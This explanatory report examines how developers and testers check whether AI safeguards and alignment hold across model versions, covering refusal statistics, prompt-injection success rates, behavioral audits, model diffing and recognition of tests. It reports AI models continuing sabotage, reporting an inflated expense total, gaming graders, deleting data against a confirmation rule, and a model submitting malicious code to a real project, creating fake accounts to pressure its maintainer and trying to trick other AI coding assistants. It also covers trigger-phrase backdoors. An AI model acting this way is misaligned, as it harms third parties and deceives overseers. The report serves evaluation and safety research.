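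Something similar happened the next year in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, but this time the API was unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three separate changes.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long pauses made the program look frozen. It explained the change to users on screen but reversed it on 7 April after they complained. On 26 March it tried to save computation by deleting Claude's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its actions. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.

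The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no problem with the line in weeks of internal testing. After further complaints, it ran a broader set of tests with individual lines of the prompt removed. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, so a fix for the new model had also made an older one worse. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

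Anthropic's account explains why the ordinary checks failed. The deletion bug appeared only in stale sessions, and human and automated code reviews missed it, as did several kinds of test. Many staff were using a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had. The three changes also affected different people at different times, so the combined reports looked like the vague complaints any product gets. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't reproduce the problems.

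Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to introduce riskier changes gradually, and to have more staff use the public build. Having staff use the public build may help most, because the other measures depend on someone thinking of the right test.

### Fixed names and moving names

A safety result is useful only if people can tell which model it describes. "GPT-4o resisted 97% of these jailbreaks" could refer to any of half a dozen models. Developers who use an API can often choose between two kinds of model name. A moving name, such as chatgpt-4o-latest, points to whichever version is newest. A fixed name, such as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11, refers to one version for as long as the company offers it.

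OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and offered developers the new version under the name gpt-5.2-chat-latest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). A business that had tested its chatbot under that name in January would have been using a different model by mid-February without changing its code.

A name that always refers to the same version of a model lets someone rerun an old test on that version, or try a new attack on it to see whether the original conclusion still holds. It also lets a business choose when to switch to a new version and test it first. For this reason, Anthropic used to recommend dated names for finished products.

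Undated model names can be misleading because similar names follow different rules. Among Anthropic's older models, an undated name such as claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the newest dated version, so the model behind it can change. From the 4.6 generation on, Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an undated name such as claude-sonnet-4-6, and to release any update under a new name.

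A deployed system can change even when the model's name stays the same. The bugs of August 2025 affected models whose weights hadn't changed, and Anthropic altered Fable 5's safeguards two days after launch without renaming it. Most people use models through apps such as ChatGPT, where they can't choose a dated version. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, it moved existing conversations to newer models automatically.

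There is also a case for changing the model behind an existing name. A fixed version doesn't get better at handling suicidal users, and its known weaknesses remain available to people who want to misuse it. Developers can keep each version stable and still deliver improvements by releasing them under a new name and setting a date by which customers must switch.

### How outsiders can detect a change

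In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou made an early attempt to track such changes by comparing the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. They reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. A model that had switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would appear to have lost an ability it never had. The study showed that the model's behavior had changed, which mattered to anyone who relied on the old answers, but it was poor evidence about the model's abilities.

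Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, avoid grading the answers at all. They ask only whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts, such as 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from a trusted reference, such as the published weights or the same service on an earlier date.
3. Collect the same number from the service being tested.
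4. Measure how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets.

The preferred measure of similarity counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same word or character. Let *A* be the average similarity between two reference answers, *B* the average between two answers from the service, and *C* the average between a reference answer and one from the service. The distance between the two sets of answers is *A* + *B* − 2*C*. If nothing has changed, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If *A* is 20, *B* is 22 and *C* is 18, the distance is 6.

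To find out whether a distance of 6 is large, the tester can combine the two sets, split them at random many times and recalculate the distance each time. If only 1% of the random splits give a distance of 6 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Such a test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. The tester chooses the false alarm rate in advance. At a rate of 5%, running the test daily on an unchanged model would produce about 18 false alarms a year, and at 1%, about four. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, Gao and colleagues' test missed a typical change about 23% of the time. Two independent tests would both miss it about 5% of the time.

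The changes in these trials included watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. The test also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the extra training was on code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much less reliable at detecting the mildest form of quantization.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. The test flagged 11 of them, while its 1% false alarm rate would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. All four of Perplexity's services failed, and one differed from Meta's published model about as much as a different company's model did. At the time, only two of the nine providers disclosed cost-saving methods that could alter answers. One of the two providers,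 Together, disclosed quantization and still passed every test.

Outsiders can't do quite the same with Claude or GPT, because they don't have the weights. They can only compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones, so someone must have saved answers from the version the developer assessed. Comparing each week's answers only with the previous week's could miss a slow drift.

Intermittent faults are especially hard to detect this way. The distance grows with the square of the share of requests affected, so a fault in 16% of requests produces only about a fortieth of the distance it would produce if it affected every request. This may help explain why complaints about Claude in August 2025 were so hard to diagnose.

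A flagged service isn't necessarily worse or more dangerous. In the Llama audit, larger distances correlated only moderately with larger differences in coding accuracy. Results also depend on the choice of prompts, as three of the 11 flagged services passed on Wikipedia passages and failed only on coding or chat prompts. A tester checking whether a model's refusals have changed would need to include requests that the model should refuse.

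## Testing whether misuse safeguards survive a new version

Changing a model can weaken its refusals even if the developer didn't intend to change them. A developer can check for this by sending the same requests to the old and new versions, both with and without the surrounding protections, and comparing the answers. If the comparison is careless, the developer can miss a real decline or see one that isn't there.

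### Building the test

The tester needs harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and harmless requests on similar subjects, which it should answer. Without the harmless ones, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Anthropic's standard set covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 responded safely to 96.34% of the harmful requests in this set, compared with 97.46% for Opus 4.8, and wrongly refused 0.09% of the harmless ones, compared with 0.35%. So Opus 5 was slightly more willing to answer both kinds.

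Both versions also need the same grader, which is usually another AI model applying written rules. A new grader can change the scores even if the answers stay the same. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 had refused 95.08% of malicious requests in a coding test. Two months later it reported 89.00% for Opus 5 on an updated version of the test. Opus 4.8 scored 89.42% on the updated test, so the two models were almost level.

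The tester should score the model both alone and with its outer protections. On claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, Opus 5 responded safely to 98.54% of harmful requests and Opus 4.8 to 98.79%. The prompt made up for most of the difference between the models, though only on claude.ai. Scoring the model alone also shows how much safety depends on the outer layers, which matters if one of them fails, as Anthropic's classifiers partly did for eleven months.

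Sometimes a developer changes what the model should refuse. Anthropic lets all Opus 5 customers look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked. A test that still labelled those requests harmful would count a deliberate decision as a failure. The developer has to relabel them and should disclose the change, because relabelling can also easily hide a real decline in the safeguards.

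### How many prompts it takes

Suppose the old version gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful prompts and the new version to 2%. On 100 prompts, that means about one failure against two, and chance could easily reverse the order. The number of prompts needed for each version is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting apparent improvements as well as declines, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. For 1% and 2%, the answer is about 2,300 prompts. Telling 1% from 1.1% would take about 163,000.

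A tester can often use fewer prompts by comparing which ones each version failed. On 2,300 prompts, the old version would fail about 23 and the new one 46. If they had 20 failures in common, there would be three prompts that only the old version failed and 26 that only the new one failed. This uneven split is much stronger evidence of a difference than the two totals, and with this much overlap about 1,000 prompts would have been enough.

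Repeating prompts helps less than adding new ones, because a model tends to treat the same prompt the same way each time. Anthropic's coding test runs 61 malicious prompts ten times each, so its 610 answers cover only 61 requests.

Dividing the results into categories makes false alarms more likely. If a tester checks 40 categories and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, about two will raise one even if nothing has changed. On average, one will look like a decline and the other like an improvement. A stricter limit of 0.125% per category would keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, but the tester would then need about 4,900 prompts per category. Retesting only the flagged categories with fresh prompts usually requires less testing, and a false decline has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing again.

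Having too few prompts in each category is just as bad. If a tester spreads 2,300 prompts over 40 categories, each gets about 58. The failure rate in a category would then have to rise from 1% to roughly 15% before the test could reliably detect the increase.

### Showing that a version is no worse

When an ordinary test finds no significant difference between two versions, they may be equally safe or the test may be too small to detect a difference. A developer that wants to claim that the new version is no worse needs a non-inferiority test like those used in medicine, with a margin set in advance. The new version passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase in failures is below that margin.

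Suppose the old version fails 2 of 200 prompts and the new one fails 4. This difference isn't statistically significant, so a developer could truthfully report no significant decline. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a 1.4-point improvement to a 3.4-point decline, so the new version would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of one point. If both versions really fail 1% of the time, the developer needs about 1,550 prompts per version for an 80% chance of passing. A margin of half a point raises this to about 6,200.

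The size of the margin should depend on how bad the harm is, not on how many prompts the developer can run. A margin of one percentage point would let a 1% failure rate almost double, which might be acceptable for crude jokes but hardly for help with weapons. If a developer compares each release only with the one before, small losses within the margin can also add up, as in biocreep, so it should sometimes compare the new version with a much older one.

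Anthropic's published figures allow a rough test of this kind. If its margins of error are 95% intervals, the rate of safe responses fell by 0.9 to 1.3 points from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 on the API, and by 0.1 to 0.4 points on claude.ai. If the test allowed a drop of up to half a point, Opus 5 would pass on claude.ai and fail on the API.

### GPT-5.1 and its predecessors

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares the two models with their GPT-5 predecessors. The scores below are the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's policies, so higher is better.

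| Test | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.812 | 0.785 | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| Harassment | 0.815 | 0.747 | 0.683 | 0.745 | 0.836 |
| Hate | 0.883 | 0.839 | 0.740 | 0.806 | 0.897 |
| Mental health | 0.466 | 0.684 | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.953 | 0.901 | 0.862 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
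| StrongReject jailbreaks | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.683 | 0.850 | 0.976 |

GPT-5.1 Thinking's scores on OpenAI's main test suggest a small general decline from its predecessor. Across the 13 categories, the score fell in ten, rose in two and stayed the same in one. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least ten of the 12 changes would be falls only about 2% of the time, though this estimate is rough because the categories probably aren't independent. In the category on minors, the failure rate about doubled, from 4.7% to 9.9%. OpenAI called the model's overall performance comparable to its predecessor's, with "light regressions" on harassment, hateful language and sexual content, which may be a little generous.

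OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations it used, so readers can't tell which of these changes are noise. The fall on harassment would be distinguishable from noise if OpenAI used about 280 or more conversations per version.

Whether GPT-5.1 Instant was an improvement depends on which earlier version it is compared with. It did better than the August version in all 13 categories, but worse than the October version on mental health, emotional reliance, violence and sexual content. OpenAI had retrained the October version to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI published both comparisons, but the one with October is fairer because that version was more recent.

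OpenAI built this test around cases that its existing models had handled badly, which puts those models at a disadvantage. A new model with just as many weaknesses in different places would score higher. Because the test favors new models in this way, GPT-5.1 Thinking's declines are harder to dismiss.

OpenAI also measured the models' answers to real users in A/B tests, and the results did not always match those from the prepared conversations. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than its predecessor on the prepared conversations but better with real users. Both results could be right, because the prepared conversations are typically very long and contain bad answers from earlier models, while most real ones are much easier. But bad answers to real users are too rare for a small A/B test to measure well, so OpenAI continues measuring after launch.

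### Attacks on agents across Claude versions

An agent that reads email or browses the web can encounter a prompt injection, a hidden instruction meant to turn it against its user. Attackers can try repeatedly, so a test needs to measure how often they succeed over many attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate after 100 would be 99%. Some targets are evidently easier to attack than others, so a tester can't calculate the success rate for repeated attempts from the single-attempt rate.

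Anthropic tests agents that operate a computer through its screen with an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, which gets 200 attempts at each of 14 test cases. These are the results with safeguards on and the model's extended thinking enabled:

| Version | Attempts that succeeded | Cases with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.61% | 2 of 14 (14.3%) |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 (57.1%) |
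| Opus 5 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |

With only 14 cases, a gap as large as the one between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 would arise by chance about 5% of the time. But attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded about eight times as often, and it also did worse with extended thinking off, so the decline was probably real.

Anthropic described Opus 4.8 as a middle ground between Opus 4.7 and the weaker Sonnet 4.6, but did not explain why it was so much easier to attack than Opus 4.7. Oddly, the attacker broke more Opus 4.8 cases with safeguards on (eight) than with them off (seven). Anthropic explained that the extra case came from a single success in 200 attempts, so it was probably noise. For coding agents, where Opus 4.8 was also slightly weaker with safeguards on, Anthropic said the new version struck a better balance between resisting attacks and avoiding false alarms. The same trade-off might explain the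 computer-use results.

According to the card's summary, safeguards closed the gap between the two versions in practice. This was true for browser agents, where attacks succeeded in 5 of 129 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 16 against Opus 4.7. But professional attackers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which gave Opus 4.8 an advantage. For computer use, a wide gap remained even with safeguards on.

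Opus 4.8 was also more willing to carry out harmful tasks for its own user. When testers asked it to misuse a computer, it refused 81.7% of the time, compared with 89.3% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that it more often began a task without considering whether the purpose might be harmful. A developer that tested only ordinary chat would have missed this drop in refusals, because the rate of safe responses there rose slightly, from 97.4% to 98.0%.

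Opus 5 reversed most of these declines. It refused 93.75% of the harmful computer tasks. With safeguards and extended thinking on, the attacker broke 4 of 40 coding scenarios, compared with 15 for Opus 4.8. On a newer set of attacks, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%.

These are large gains, but Gray Swan had trained the coding attacker on earlier models, and a new attacker aimed at Opus 5 might do better. Anthropic was still setting up a competition in which people would attack Opus 5 directly. It also ran its cybersecurity jailbreak tests on an earlier snapshot, because it expected the safeguards to work equally well on the final model.

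### How safeguards weaken unintentionally

A model's refusals depend on the same weights as its other behavior, so training it for one purpose can also change when it refuses. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary, harmless instructions and found that both then answered harmful requests more often. More recently, the insecure-code experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed that narrow training can harm a model's behavior beyond the trained task, though those training examples were themselves flawed.

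Developers can also weaken safeguards by improving something else. Training a model to refuse fewer harmless requests may also make it refuse fewer harmful ones. A model that follows instructions more closely may also follow an attacker's instructions more closely, as SplxAI suspected of GPT-4.1. A more helpful refusal can reveal too much. In one test, Opus 5 refused to help with fake social media accounts but explained its reasons in enough detail to help someone anticipate how platforms detect such accounts.

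Safeguards outside the model can become less effective even when they haven't changed. A classifier trained to recognise one model's harmful answers might miss the same content from a model that writes differently. Developers therefore need to retest an unchanged classifier whenever they change the model whose answers it checks.

### Why fixed tests go stale

A fixed test makes versions comparable, but it becomes less useful over time, partly because newer models score close to the maximum. For this reason, Anthropic dropped a set of harder requests that it had introduced only with Opus 4.6, and later replaced its old prompt-injection benchmark.

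The attackers used in these tests also improve. Gray Swan's standard attacker could not break Anthropic's latest models in coding tasks, so the two companies trained a stronger one. With extended thinking on and safeguards off, the new attacker broke Opus 4.8 in 57.5% of scenarios. A developer that had kept the old attacker would have reported almost perfect security. Figures from different system cards may therefore not be comparable. For example, VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in computer use succeeded 57.1% of the time with safeguards on, but Anthropic may have used a different attacker in that test.

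In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. A model that passed every older test might still be vulnerable to it. Test questions can also leak into the training data, and the model then learns the answers to them. Anthropic kept the 129 scenarios in its browser test out of training.

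A developer can keep some prompts fixed to track changes over time and add new attacks at each release, running them on both the old and new versions. If it replaces a test, it should run the old and new tests on the same model at least once. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a change in the score came from the model or the test.

### Measuring the effort to break in

Another approach is to measure how much work it takes to defeat a model's safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months. AISI nevertheless found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

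In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. This doesn't mean that progress had stopped at six or seven hours, because the models and requests may have differed, and the time also depends on the attackers' skill and prior knowledge. Davies found that biological requests took about five hours and other harmful content took 10 minutes.

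Effort can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates the cost of getting reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models under the same conditions. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. A developer could use the same method on successive versions of one model, and a fall from $10,000 to $300 would be much easier to interpret than a small change in a refusal rate.

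Greater capability doesn't seem to make a model much harder to jailbreak. Davies found that scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. He attributed improvements in resistance to developers' work on safeguards rather than to greater intelligence.

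## Testing whether alignment survives a new version

A model can refuse every harmful request and still misbehave on its own initiative, for example by hiding a mistake or breaking into a computer to finish a task. A conclusion that a model won't do such things is harder to carry forward to the next version than an upper limit on its ability, and good behavior is also harder to measure. AISI points out that testers have to find out whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, not just whether it can.

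### Small changes in training, large changes in conduct

Training GPT-4o on insecure code made it misbehave far outside coding, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In one variation, the code in the training examples was insecure only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model misbehaved only when it saw that phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

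The damage can also be easy to undo. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behavior. So the amount of extra training is a poor guide to how much a model's behavior has changed.

Conduct also varies a lot between released models. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe a test of whether a model will sabotage safety research while working as a coding assistant inside an AI company. In one form of the test, AISI starts the model partway through a session in which it is already sabotaging the work, to see whether it carries on. Anthropic published these AISI results for five Claude models:

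| Model | Continued the sabotage | Reasoning didn't match output | Told real sessions from imitations when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.8% | 2.7% | 72% |
| Mythos Preview | 1.7% | 5.0% | 84% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 86% |
| Mythos 5 | 13.6% | 15.6% | 88% |
| Opus 5 (pre-release snapshot) | 0.1% | 1.6% | 95% |

The sabotage rate for Mythos 5 was eight times the rate for Mythos Preview, so anyone who had assumed the two models would behave alike would have badly underestimated it. Six weeks later, the rate for Opus 5 was almost zero.

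### Automated behavioral audits

Anthropic's broadest test of conduct is an automated audit, in which one model probes the new version and another scores it. For Opus 5 it worked like this:

1. Anthropic drew up about 1,600 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. They covered attempts at misuse, opportunities to misbehave and ordinary use.
2. An investigator model acted out each scenario. It wrote the system prompt, played the user and supplied tools, some simulated and some running on an isolated computer. It could also rewind a conversation and try another approach.
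3. A judge model read the transcript and scored it on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving the user or using tools recklessly.
4. Anthropic averaged the scores over about 3,200 sessions per model and compared Opus 5 with Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

The averages mean little by themselves, because the judge scores nearly every session on every dimension, regardless of topic. They can also hide rare, severe failures. A model that got the worst score, 10, in 16 of the 1,600 scenarios and the best score, 1, in the rest would average 1.09, which looks excellent. A developer therefore needs to compare the worst sessions as well as the averages.

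The audit also changes between releases. In May, Anthropic audited Opus 4.8 using about 1,300 descriptions, 23 of which continued real sessions where the model had a good opportunity to undermine the company. By July, 163 descriptions continued sessions of this kind. Scores from the two system cards are therefore not directly comparable, but each card compares several models on the same version of the audit.

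Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures. In a separate test of how honestly models report on their own coding work, Opus 4.8 was dishonest about a fifth as often as Mythos Preview. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 and cooperated with misuse less than any other model Anthropic tested.

But Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Mythos 5. In one session, a system reminder instructed Opus 5 to get fresh confirmation from the user before deleting data. It quoted the rule in its reasoning, treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as confirmation, and deleted 120 jobs. A developer that looked only at the overall score would have missed this weakness.

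Anthropic also audited Opus 5 with its safeguards on, which meant Opus 4.8 took over some requests. The combination behaved slightly worse on some dimensions because the older model was less well aligned. Anthropic still considers the combination safer, since Opus 4.8 can do less harm.

An audit can find a decline in alignment only if it is sensitive enough to detect the problem. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment.

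### Replaying real conversations

The scenarios in an audit are invented, and real users do things that nobody thinks to include. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a way to test a new version on past conversations:

1. OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations from people who allow it to use their data, and removes identifying information.
2. The new version writes its own answer at a point where an older model originally answered.
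3. OpenAI counts how often the new answers show any of 20 unwanted behaviors, such as lying about tools. It also looks for kinds of misbehavior that it hasn't seen before.
4. After release, it takes the same measurements on real conversations and checks them against the forecast.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tried this on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

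The researchers compared the replay forecasts with the assumption that each behavior would stay as common as it was in the previous model's real use. Replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where a behavior's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It also beat forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts in all four cases where the researchers compared the two.

This is encouraging, but 11 cases are not many. If the two methods were equally good, replay would still do better in at least eight of the 11 about 11% of the time. The researchers had also picked behaviors that changed a lot, so the old rates were bound to do badly. For a behavior that hardly changes, the old rate may be a good forecast, but a developer can't tell in advance which behaviors will hardly change.

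Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. In OpenAI's trials, models showed signs of treating the conversation as a test about as often during replay as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests.

The method has limits, partly because the earlier turns in each conversation come from an old model. A new version might gradually encourage someone's delusion over 20 messages, but replaying only the last answer wouldn't show this. Agents are even harder to replay, because each action changes what happens next. And if a behavior occurs once in a million conversations, even replaying all 1.3 million would probably turn up only one or two examples.

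Outsiders can't easily repeat the work because the conversations are private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public conversations could replace them. Some failures will still appear only after launch. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to find these failures from how people respond to bad answers.

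### Model diffing

In model diffing, researchers search two versions for any difference between them and only then ask whether it matters. This can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. One common approach looks inside the networks:

1. Run both versions on the same large collection of text and record their internal activity.
2. Train a separate tool to break that activity into recurring patterns, many of which correspond to a topic or style.
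3. List the patterns that are much stronger in the new version, and read the passages that activate them.
4. Turn a pattern up or down artificially and see whether the model's conduct changes.

Wang and colleagues used this kind of comparison on models before and after training on bad examples. They found a pattern associated with morally dubious characters in the training text. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. They did not have to guess beforehand that training on insecure code would make a model act like one of these characters.

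The tools can mislead, however. In 2025, Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues showed that one popular tool sometimes labelled patterns as new when both versions had them. Ordinary post-training also makes many changes, most of them harmless, so someone has to decide which ones deserve attention. The method probably works best on two versions of the same base model, because two separately pretrained models may differ so much that a list of differences is of little use.

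A simpler method needs no access to the network's internals. A tester gives both versions thousands of identical prompts, asks another model to suggest how the answers differ, and checks each suggestion on fresh prompts. This method will miss any difference that doesn't show in the answers.

Anthropic's work on Opus 5 suggests that such hidden differences are possible. It used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. While checking expenses in one task, Opus 5 noticed that it was about to count a receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would mention the overlap, but the tool's description of its internal activity at that point included "the grader likely won't care". Opus 5 then reported the inflated total without comment. Anthropic ran this analysis mainly on an early snapshot of Opus 5, and only on sessions that other monitoring had already flagged.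 Running it on matched sessions from two versions would show whether this behavior was becoming more common.

### When a newer version recognises more tests

A better score on an alignment test may mean that the new version behaves better, or only that it recognises the test more often. If a model recognises a fraction *r* of tests, misbehaves at rate *u* when it doesn't recognise one, and never misbehaves when it does, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of (1 − *r*) × *u*. If *u* is 60% for both the old and new versions, but the old one recognises 2% of tests and the new one 95%, the measured rate falls from about 59% to 3%, even though both versions would be equally dangerous in real use.

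Newer Claude models are better at telling real sessions from imitations when asked. AISI showed them pairs containing one of each, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Opus 4.7 scored 72%, Opus 4.8 86% and Opus 5 95%. Opus 4.8 also easily distinguished Anthropic's fully simulated audit sessions from real ones, but had more trouble with sessions that continued real work on an isolated computer. Anthropic called the result for simulated sessions concerning because those sessions are its best tool for predicting how models will behave in many high-stakes settings.

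A model that can recognize a test when asked may not check for one while it works. In the test of continued sabotage, Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 2.8% of sessions. Even if it would have continued the sabotage in all of those sessions without that suspicion, its rate would have been about 3%, still far below Mythos 5's 13.6%. Stated suspicion therefore can't explain the improvement. Unstated recognition might explain it, and AISI warns that models can act on such recognition to some extent.

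Researchers can also weaken a model's internal representation of being tested and see whether it behaves worse. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.8 and found only moderate effects. This is somewhat reassuring, provided Anthropic weakened the right representation.

Anthropic found a related warning sign in Opus 4.8's training. In about 0.1% of the episodes it reviewed, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic saw no increase in bad behavior as a result, but called this the most concerning trend in the model's training. If the trend continued, later versions could get better at looking good in tests without behaving any better elsewhere.

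### The Mythos 5 incident and its replays

In July 2026 AISI asked Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had left internet access on and switched the cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

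In the worst case, a model submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. The set-up contributed to the behavior because AISI hadn't told the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

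Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this was an honest mistake. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added as many as 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet access. Separately, they asked it whether attacking would cause harm.

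With more clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely to say that the attack would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25. So a developer that tests a new version only by asking what it would do could be falsely reassured.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of a similar kind:

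| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

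GPT-5.5 had a perfect score, but mostly because it predicted that an attack would fail. That kind of restraint disappears once a successor can get past the obstacles, and OpenAI's next two models in the table attacked more often. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs, and recognised the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't tell how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the improvement comes from better training or awareness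 of tests.

In Anthropic's own audit, by contrast, Opus 5 mentioned that it was being tested less often than Mythos 5 did. How often a model recognizes a test evidently depends on the test, so a developer needs to measure this separately on each test it uses to compare versions.

A model that believes nothing around it is real can distort results in the other direction, because it may be more willing to attack than it would be in real life. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result is hard to interpret. But Mythos 5 had called real targets simulated, so testers can't dismiss an attack just because the model said it was in a simulation.

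### Judges from the same family

Anthropic used Mythos 5 as the judge in its audit of Opus 5 and published the results less than two weeks before AISI reported that Mythos 5 had attacked real people. Järviniemi and colleagues later found that Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than any other model they compared. For example, it treated a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep one. A judge with this weakness might accept similar justifications from the model it is scoring.

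A judge that is always a little too lenient does less harm in a comparison, because its leniency helps both versions about equally. The comparison goes wrong if the new version has become better at producing excuses that convince the judge. Monitors can fail in a similar way. In another incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that its monitoring system would probably not have flagged the model's behavior, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions seem justified.

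Anthropic checked its audit of Opus 4.8 by using two investigator models, Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without misuse safeguards. They generally agreed, and switching from one to the other never reversed a significant result. The results are therefore less likely to depend on one investigator's quirks, but both investigators were Claude models and could miss the same problems.

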